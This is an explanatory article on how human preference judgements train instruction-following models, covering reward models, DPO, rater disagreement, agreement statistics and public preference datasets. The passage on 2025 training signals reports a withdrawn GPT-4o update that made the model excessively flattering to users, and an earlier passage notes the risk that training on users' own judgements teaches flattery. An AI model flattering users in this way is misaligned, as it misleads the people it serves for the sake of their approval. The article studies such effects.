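# Human feedback for training instruction-following models: bias, disagreement and inconsistency

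## How human judgements are turned into a training signal

Human feedback consists of people's judgements of a model's answers, such as which of two is better, how good one is, or whether it deserves a thumbs up. Developers use these judgements to train instruction-following models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which try to carry out requests written in ordinary language. People disagree about the same pair of answers, and one person can give different verdicts on different days. The wording or layout of the question can affect both kinds of inconsistency. Training converts the judgements into numbers, and how much these variations harm or help the model depends a good deal on the method of conversion.

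In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A model with only this training may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this as a gap between two objectives, continuing a webpage and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address it, they retrained OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. That model has since been superseded, but later methods still build on the way it was trained.

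OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team used about 13,000 prompts with example answers to fine-tune GPT-3, which means continuing its training on a small, chosen set of examples. Contractors then ranked several model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, without human labels, to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The resulting models were named InstructGPT, and raters preferred the answers of the one with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training mostly reflected the preferences of their own contractors and researchers,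 not "human values" in any broader sense.

### One prompt through the pipeline

For example, the fine-tuned model might be given the prompt "Explain compound interest to a fifteen-year-old" and sample two answers, which differ because sampling involves chance. Answer A follows £100 in a savings account for three years. Answer B gives the general formula and defines every symbol. A rater reads both and picks A.

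The training data usually includes only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, without the rater's reason or the strength of the preference. Some interfaces do ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers who collected eight levels of preference still reduced them to a binary choice for the reward model. The chosen answer may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

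When several raters judge the same pair, their judgements have to be combined. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this aggregation, for instance by majority vote, as a separate stage between the raters and the reward model. Pooled judgements can mislead the reward model. Often, though, each pair has only one judgement. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, keeps one of four available judgements at random to imitate typical data collection.

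The reward model is commonly a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it produces a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. Fitting it requires a rule that links scores to choices. The popular one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Put another way, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

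loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.0 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.6 gives a predicted probability of 0.646 that a rater picks A. The rater picked A, so the loss is −log(0.646), or 0.44 with natural logarithms. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has size 1 − 0.646 = 0.354, and training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to it. With a step size of 0.5, A moves to 1.18 and B to 0.22, and the predicted probability rises to 0.72.

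If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been 1.04 and the force 0.646, nearly twice as large. The same step would have lowered A to 0.68 and raised B to 0.72, reversing their order. An unexpected judgement moves the scores more than an expected one, whether it reflects a considered preference or a misclick. In a real reward model, the step changes the network's weights instead of two separate scores, so the scores of other answers that resemble A and B also shift.

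A Bradley-Terry reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change them. Scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Because comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent, shuffling them all into one pool made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, meaning it fit its examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together. In a separate test, they divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted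 the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests the models had learned something these raters shared, though all of them were hired through the same channels.

The reward model now takes the rater's place. The language model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm, in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. The quantity to maximise is

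average of [ r(prompt, answer) ] − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those the raters saw, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

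This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the earlier example, A scored 1.0 and B scored 0.4. If the starting model was equally likely to write either, then with β at 1 the best policy writes A 1.8 times as often as B, the same odds as among the raters. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 400 times as often. Real training only approximates the best policy, but a 65 to 35 split among raters can still become near-certainty in the model, depending largely on the developer's choice of β.

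Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the same records of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO replaces each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing that answer and the starting model's. Each comparison therefore directly trains the policy to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

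### Forms of feedback

Comparisons are the standard material, but people can express a judgement in other ways.

| Form | What the person does | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie or a strength of preference | Raters; users, when a product shows them two answers |
| Rating | Scores one answer on a fixed scale, overall or by attribute | Raters |
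| Marked passage | Flags the particular words or sentences that are good or bad | Raters |
| Written comment | Explains what is wrong, missing or good | Raters and users |
| Thumbs | Approves or disapproves of a single answer | Users |
| Behaviour | Selects, edits, abandons or keeps using, usually with no thought of judging | Users |

Each form of feedback is used differently in training. For ratings, Wang and colleagues train a reward model to predict the scores by minimising the squared error. For written comments, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives the model its own first answer and a person's comment, and has it write several revisions. A scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the model then trains on that revision. A thumbs down isn't paired with a preferred answer, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not apply directly. Lambert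 points to algorithms for such one-sided signals, including Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. User behaviour can also provide a signal. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures per request, and Lambert describes image companies training on which one the user selects. The choice of format also affects the judgements people make.

A rater works from written guidelines and usually reads a stranger's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might misread what a prompt's writer wanted. Users judging answers to their own prompts know what they wanted, but people also like hearing their own views repeated. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, with raising the still-open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers at all, given the risk of training the model to flatter.

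### The place of human judgements in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's reward model learned from human comparisons alone. Current training adds at least three other kinds of signal. AI feedback replaces the rater with a model that judges answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader, often a model, applies to each answer, so a person's judgement enters once, when they write the list. Some rewards come from automatic checks. A program can test whether a mathematical answer is right or, in an example of Lambert's, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g. To judge whether the poem is good, the developer still needs a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

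In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering, OpenAI gave an unusually direct account of its mixture of training signals in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI says it fine-tunes a model on ideal answers from people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of intended behaviour), and whether users like them. Their relative weights, which OpenAI did not publish, shape the result. The withdrawn update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary signal.

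OpenAI's 2026 documents are less specific on this point. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, covers interactions from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier GPT models. It contains no figure for comparisons or ratings. The *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model attributes part of an improvement in alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not identify who or what does the grading.

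Anthropic confirms that people still compare answers. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that workers on outside data platforms carry out "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. An undated Anthropic notice on model training describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The notice lists users' feedback as a source of data and mentions human ratings alongside Constitutional AI, a method in which a written set of principles guides training. Anthropic explains elsewhere that these principles are also used "to make judgments about outputs", which is AI feedback. The system card's passages on training and crowd workers don't give the number of workers or comparisons, or how much weight human judgements carry relative to other training signals.

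So both companies still use human feedback, but how much it counts is not public. Lambert likewise says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Cost is one reason to use less human feedback. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around $500,000, and many newer teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Even among open-weight models, Lambert knew of none in 2026 whose developers had released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

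### Datasets that recur

Because the laboratories keep their data private, most of what researchers know about variation between raters comes from public datasets. Five of these datasets appear repeatedly below.

Anthropic's helpful-harmless data comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest of two answers, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so their individual preferences strongly influence it.

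*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a much broader range of people. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The researchers steered many of the conversations towards values and controversial topics, where they expected disagreement. All participants spoke English.

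*ResponseRank* describes MultiPref as a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. The 227 raters also recorded how strong their preferences were.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three raters, from a pool of about 1,000 in the United States, scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues dropped items whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, and the final dataset excludes about half of all the annotations they collected. The published scores therefore understate how much the raters disagreed.

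Unlike the other four, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had raters judge requests without seeing any answers. The same 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and most of the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline.

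## What counts as an error, and how agreement is measured

A user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a song whose chorus contains a slur. Answer A quotes the chorus in full, and answer B masks the slur with asterisks. Four raters choose B and one chooses A. Whether the rater who chose A made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted the judgements to represent. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

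Under extension, raters stand in for the developer's own staff, who lack the time to judge every case. A rater makes an error by choosing a response the developer would not have chosen. If the developer would have chosen A, the fifth rater was right and the four who chose B made an error, and the developer has no reason to defer to them just because they are the majority.

When judgements are treated as evidence, raters help the developer find something out. Coyne puts offensive words in songs in this category, because offensiveness depends on what a community finds offensive. The five choices are then a very small poll. The fifth suggests that part of the community does not mind the slur, so deleting it would make the poll less accurate. Judgements can also be evidence about a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct. In that case, the lone dissenter may be the only pharmacist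 in the group, and the developer should consider that possibility when weighing the dissent.

In the authority role, the raters decide the question, so a dissenting choice is a vote that can be outvoted, not an error. Coyne says the raters must be a random or representative group, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decision. He recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

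| Role | What a judgement stands for | A dissenting judgement | Do agreement statistics fit? | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would have said | An error, if the developer sides with the majority | Yes, as do the developer's own labels | Usually one winning label |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | A clue, weighted by expertise | Yes | Usually one winning label |
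| Evidence about a community | The spread of views | Part of the finding | No | The share choosing each answer |
| Authority | A decision by representatives | A vote | No | Open to argument; majority rule is the usual default |

Developers rarely state which role they have in mind. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers acknowledged aligning it to their own preferences and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the team less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let the crowdworkers behind the helpful-harmless data interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. A team can defeat its own purpose if its methods don't fit the role, for example by dismissing raters for disagreeing with it when it wants to learn community standards.

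Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, start from the task instead of the role. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Judging whether a sentence is sexist draws on the rater's own experience and beliefs, so they would keep and study the disagreement. The two schemes differ on matters of taste that a developer is entitled to settle. Coyne treats the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mainly as extension, so a rater can be wrong about what the developer wants even though neither tone is better as a matter of fact. Kraus and Kroll also warn that raters make ordinary slips on subjective tasks, because of tiredness or unclear guidelines, so the fact that a task is subjective does not settle how much of the disagreement is worth keeping.

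### The parts of a judgement

One way to separate slips from differences of outlook is to treat a rating as a sum:

rating = item + outlook + occasion + format + residual

The item's quality is the part of a rating that stays the same regardless of who judges the answer, when they judge it or how the page looks. Outlook is a rater's lasting tendency, such as strictness or a preference for detail. Occasion covers mood, tiredness and whatever the rater has just read. Format covers the wording of the question, the scale and the order of the answers. The residual is everything else, including misclicks.

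Suppose an answer's quality is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Rater 1 likes detail and adds a point, while rater 2 prefers brevity and subtracts one. The page layout raises everyone's rating by half a point. On Monday, rater 1 gives the answer 7.5 and rater 2 gives it 5.5. On Friday, rater 1 is tired and gives the same answer 6.5.

The two-point gap between the raters on Monday is disagreement, and the one-point drop in rater 1's score is instability. The half point from the layout is bias, because averaging the scores of a thousand raters whose outlooks balance out would still give 6.5 instead of 6. Misclicks and passing moods that raise scores as often as they lower them are random error, which would cancel out in the same average. A researcher can observe disagreement and instability directly, and uses random error and bias to explain them.

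Which parts of a rater's judgment count as bias depends on the rater's role. If raters stand in for a developer who wants short answers, a rater's preference for detail is a bias, however sincere and lasting it is. If raters have the authority to decide what makes a good answer, their own views are what the developer asked for.

Comparing two answers removes some rater biases. A strict rater marks both answers down by the same amount, so the strictness cancels out. A preference for detail does not cancel out when one answer is longer, and neither does a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first.

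Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics long used in language testing, estimates how much each part contributes to the variance. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method on simulated data in which three human raters score 120 written requests from 0 to 5. Differences between the requests account for 62% of the variance in the scores, and differences in the raters' strictness for another 10%. The remaining 28% combines the raters' reactions to particular requests, the effect of the occasion, and the residual. Each rater scored each request only once, so no statistical method can divide that 28% further. Researchers would need the same rater to judge the same item again, and to see it in more than one format. A dataset with a single judgement per pair of answers can't even separate the rater's outlook from the quality of the answers.

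The sum also assumes that the rater had a view to report, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some responses come from people with no underlying preference.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of options, because raters agree by chance more often when there are fewer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired raters each picked the best of four texts. They agreed 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summaries. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two.

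Cohen's kappa corrects for guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To work one by hand, suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 45 + 28 = 73 pairs. If each had chosen at random but kept the same totals, both would have picked A in 0.60 × 0.57 = 34.2% of cases and both would have picked B in 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 51.4%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.44, which means the raters achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance.

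The correction can change how two results compare. If raters use all the options equally often, 44% agreement on four options and 63% on two give almost the same kappa, 0.25 and 0.26. Kappa also falls when one label is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for harm. They agree that 88 are harmless and 2 are harmful, and each flags 5 that the other does not. They agree on 90% of the answers, but they would agree on 87% by chance, so kappa is only 0.23.

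On a scale with several points, ordinary kappa treats a one-point difference as a complete disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Negative values point to systematic disagreement (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025). Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing judgements and with several kinds of scale. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa (a version for larger groups) when every rater sees every item, and alpha when not every rater does. Wang and colleagues chose weighted Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2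 because its roughly 1,000 raters rarely judged the same sets of items, although Kraus and Kroll recommend alpha in that situation.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

In Kishore's simulated human scores, this comes to 0.62. If only the order of the items matters, differences in the raters' strictness drop out of the formula, and the figure rises to 0.69. A published ICC means little unless its authors state which version they used.

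All the chance-corrected measures depend on how much the items differ. In the final HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness and correctness scores have a standard deviation of about 1.27 points, and raters reach a weighted kappa of 0.79 on both. For coherence, complexity and verbosity, the standard deviations are between 0.65 and 0.76, and the kappas between 0.43 and 0.55. Raters may have judged coherence as carefully as helpfulness and still reached a lower kappa, because nearly all the answers were coherent, averaging 3.6 out of 4, which left little real difference to agree about.

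### Published levels of agreement

Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable, as Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) point out in *Same Words, Different Judgments*.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, reports that raters and researchers preferred the same summary 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Both figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on those they had discussed. Raters were more likely to agree with the researchers because the team showed them its own choices during training and kept those who agreed with it often enough.

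The 63% figure for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data comes from a different kind of project and measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers on about 320 comparisons, not among the crowdworkers themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this agreement as poor but suggests that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Anthropic had not selected these workers for agreeing with its researchers, so part of the gap between 63% and 77% may reflect the raters' role rather than how careful they were. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a later team had new people judge items from the same data. They matched the original choices 59% of the time, and their alpha with one another was 0.25.

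Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student raters agreed much more often about which answer was less harmful than about which was more helpful.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared three groups: trained in-house experts, members of the public, and an AI group that relied mainly on GPT-4. The experts and the public judged 209 pairs of answers, marking the first as better, the same or worse. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other saw a tie. Agreement rose to 77% among pairs marked better or worse.

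The AI group, which used GPT-4, judged only 85 items, which the team had picked mainly because the experts and the public disagreed about them. It matched the experts on 64% of these items and the public on 44%. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the human raters' 70% to argue that AI raters agree with experts less than human raters do. But because of how the 85 items were picked, we cannot tell from this comparison which raters are more reliable.

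Filtering makes an even larger difference. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues first measured a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed raters they did not trust and kept only the three judgements that agreed most on each item. Dropping the items still in dispute raised it to 0.791. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a later dataset filtered in much the same way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.389 for all the HelpSteer2 judgements, based on the difference between each rater's scores for the two answers, and 0.268 for MultiPref, whose raters compared the answers directly.

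Filtering can inflate agreement even when raters are only guessing. If five raters each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would choose the same one, so keeping the three judgements that agree most would produce perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is smaller in HelpSteer, because its scales have more than two points and many items had fewer than five raters. But 0.890 still measures agreement only among the judgements kept after filtering, and 0.268 or 0.389 is a better guide to how much people agree when first asked.

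Careful raters can also have low agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model answers about mental health, and their ICC was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the factor. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical philosophy, and their ratings differed systematically.

| Year | Source | What people judged | Whose judgements | Agreement |
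|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts | Raters and researchers | 44% (sentiment), 38% (summaries) |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two summaries | Raters and researchers; researchers only | 77%; 73% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to instructions | Raters who supplied training data; other raters | 73%; 77% |
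| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Better of two answers | Raters and researchers | About 63% |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Helpfulness; harmlessness | Raters | 70%; 86% |
| 2024 | Yan and colleagues | Better, same or worse | Experts and the public | 70% |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref; HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Raters | Weighted kappa 0.268; 0.389 |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Raters | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
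| 2025 | *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Helpful-harmless pairs, judged again | Raters | Alpha 0.25 |
| 2026 | *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Mental health answers | Psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

### From agreement to accuracy and reliability

Where a right answer exists, agreement gives a rough idea of how often raters find it. Suppose each rater is right with the same probability p on every pair, and raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

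agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For agreement of 73%, the square root of 0.46 is 0.68, so p is 84%. For agreement of 63%, p is about 75%. Two raters could therefore each be right about three times out of four and still agree only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides figures for a rough check. Raters agreed with one another, and with the researchers, about 72% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 83%. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher of the same accuracy on 78% of pairs. When the team used majority votes of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

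The formula overestimates accuracy when errors cluster on hard items. If raters always found the right answer on 44% of pairs and tossed a coin on the others, they would still agree 72% of the time, but their accuracy would be 72%, not 83%, and majority voting would not help. The improvement from voting suggests that much of the disagreement among OpenAI's raters was the kind that averaging removes, at least when the standard is the researchers' own preference.

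For ratings, the corresponding question is how many raters are enough. Broukhim and colleagues, who compared judgements of text and speech, found an ICC of 0.24 for a single rating of a written answer. Real differences between answers thus made up 24% of the variance, and everything else made up 76%. Averaging the ratings of nine people leaves the first part alone and divides the second by nine, to about 8.4%. The reliability of the average is then 24 / (24 + 8.4), or 0.74. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula:

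reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. Broukhim and colleagues measured 0.738 for averages of about nine raters, as the formula predicts. Three raters would reach 0.49, and a reliability of 0.90 would take 29.

### Why agreement does not show validity

A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Both calculations above treat whatever raters have in common as the truth, so neither can detect a mistake that the raters share.

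Suppose raters ignore quality and pick the longer answer 84% of the time. Two such raters will agree on 73% of pairs, the same rate as two raters who pick the better answer 84% of the time. If the longer answer is better in only half the pairs, the raters who go by length are right half the time. Using the majority vote of nine of them would make the labels look far more dependable, because the majority would pick the longer answer in about 99% of pairs, but it wouldn't make the labels more accurate.

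Kishore simulated scores from AI raters that shared a bias toward length. Their average score correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and met the usual benchmarks for agreement with people. Yet for each standard deviation of extra length, the AI score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score. A preference that all raters share looks like a property of the item, so it increases measured reliability. Kishore exposed the bias only by checking whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with length. This check worked because the simulated humans did not share the bias, but real human raters might.

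Pursuing agreement can damage validity. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence at UCLA in which the researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would share.

To test validity, a developer needs a standard from outside the group of raters, and the right standard depends on the role. For extension, the developer can use its own labels. For factual questions, someone has to check the facts. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to reward honesty but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Two workers could easily have agreed on such an answer, and neither would have found the error without trying the link.

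## Why raters disagree about the same answers

MultiPref's raters disagreed a great deal, with a weighted kappa of only 0.268. How a developer should respond depends on why they disagreed. Collecting more judgements of each pair will help if the raters were careless, but if they wanted different things from an answer, it will only measure the split more precisely.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) examines individual raters' judgements in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to find out why raters disagree. Previously, only the combined labels for these datasets had been public.

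### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as divided if raters disagreed about which was better, unless all their preferences were slight. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and marked their preferences as slight or significant, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's raters had only scored the answers separately, so the team treated a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

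The team drew up a list of causes from 100 pairs of answers that raters disagreed on in each dataset. Three authors then labelled another 50 such pairs from each dataset with every cause that seemed to apply.

| Class | Cause | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
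| Style | Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task at all | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
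| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors in the answers | Mistakes that raters miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The first answer was a short speech about being robust and scalable, and the second showed a command prompt ready for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In a MultiPref prompt, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters had to choose between a 356-word answer that listed factors to consider and a 53-word answer that left the choice to personal preference.

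Errors in the answers can also make raters disagree. Another HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One answer recommended Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes. Both methods solve other problems, so raters who knew the subject would have had little reason to prefer either answer, while others might have chosen by tone.

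Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models reflect this disagreement. A Bradley-Terry model should give each answer a probability near 50% when raters are evenly split. They trained one on MultiPref's majority labels and tested it on 500 unseen examples. The model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 79% when no rater had opposed the majority's choice, 80% when raters were divided, and 82% when each answer had raters who significantly preferred it. The corresponding figures for HelpSteer2 were 75%, 72% and 73%.

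Training on every individual judgement instead of the majority label lowered the MultiPref figures to 67% for agreed pairs and 66% for divided ones. The model became less confident overall but did not learn which pairs divide people. A small gap between two answers' scores did not reliably indicate disagreement either. Given one divided and one agreed pair, choosing the pair with the smaller gap identified the divided one 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer did somewhat better.

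Developers also use language models as judges when they compare finished systems. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tried named a winner about as often when raters were divided (74% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When raters had split over whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who has chosen to have the model refuse whenever some users would object will therefore lose points for that policy.

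### How much of the disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They found no error label on 86% of the pairs of answers that raters disagreed on in MultiPref, and on 76% of those in HelpSteer2. But their method cannot really support a conclusion that firm.

The error category covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts. The list has no category for a rater who was tired, skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. If a rater misclicks on the necklace question, the pair still has one long answer and one short one, so a coder will probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The team coded only pairs that raters disagreed on. If answers differ in length just as often when raters agree, length may have little to do with the disagreement.

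The coders also disagreed among themselves. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and an alpha that counts partial matches was 0.68 and 0.62. The percentages come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, so an error share of 14% could easily be 8% or 20% in the full data. Most pairs have more than one label, so it is often unclear which cause mattered. For example, a rater may have rejected a long answer because of its length or because it contained a mistake.

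Raters with the same tastes can still disagree often because they make mistakes, so a high rate of disagreement does not by itself show that their tastes differ. If four raters want the same thing and each independently picks the better answer 88% of the time, all four will agree on only 60% of pairs (0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴), ignoring ties. They will split on the other 40%, which is about the rate in MultiPref. Such mistakes seem to explain much of the disagreement among OpenAI's summarisation raters.

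In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) started from labels that looked wrong rather than pairs that divided raters. They scored Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark, and compared the scores with the original human choices. The scores from all eight models contradicted the human label in 7% of the data, and those from most of the models contradicted it in another 19%. The team then had three people judge each of 160 items, which covered the range of agreement between the models and the original labels. The raters could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they had to explain their choices.

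From the explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability. Their shares vary enormously with the kind of item.

| Source of unreliability | Label contradicted by all eight models | Both answers bad | New raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake in the label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
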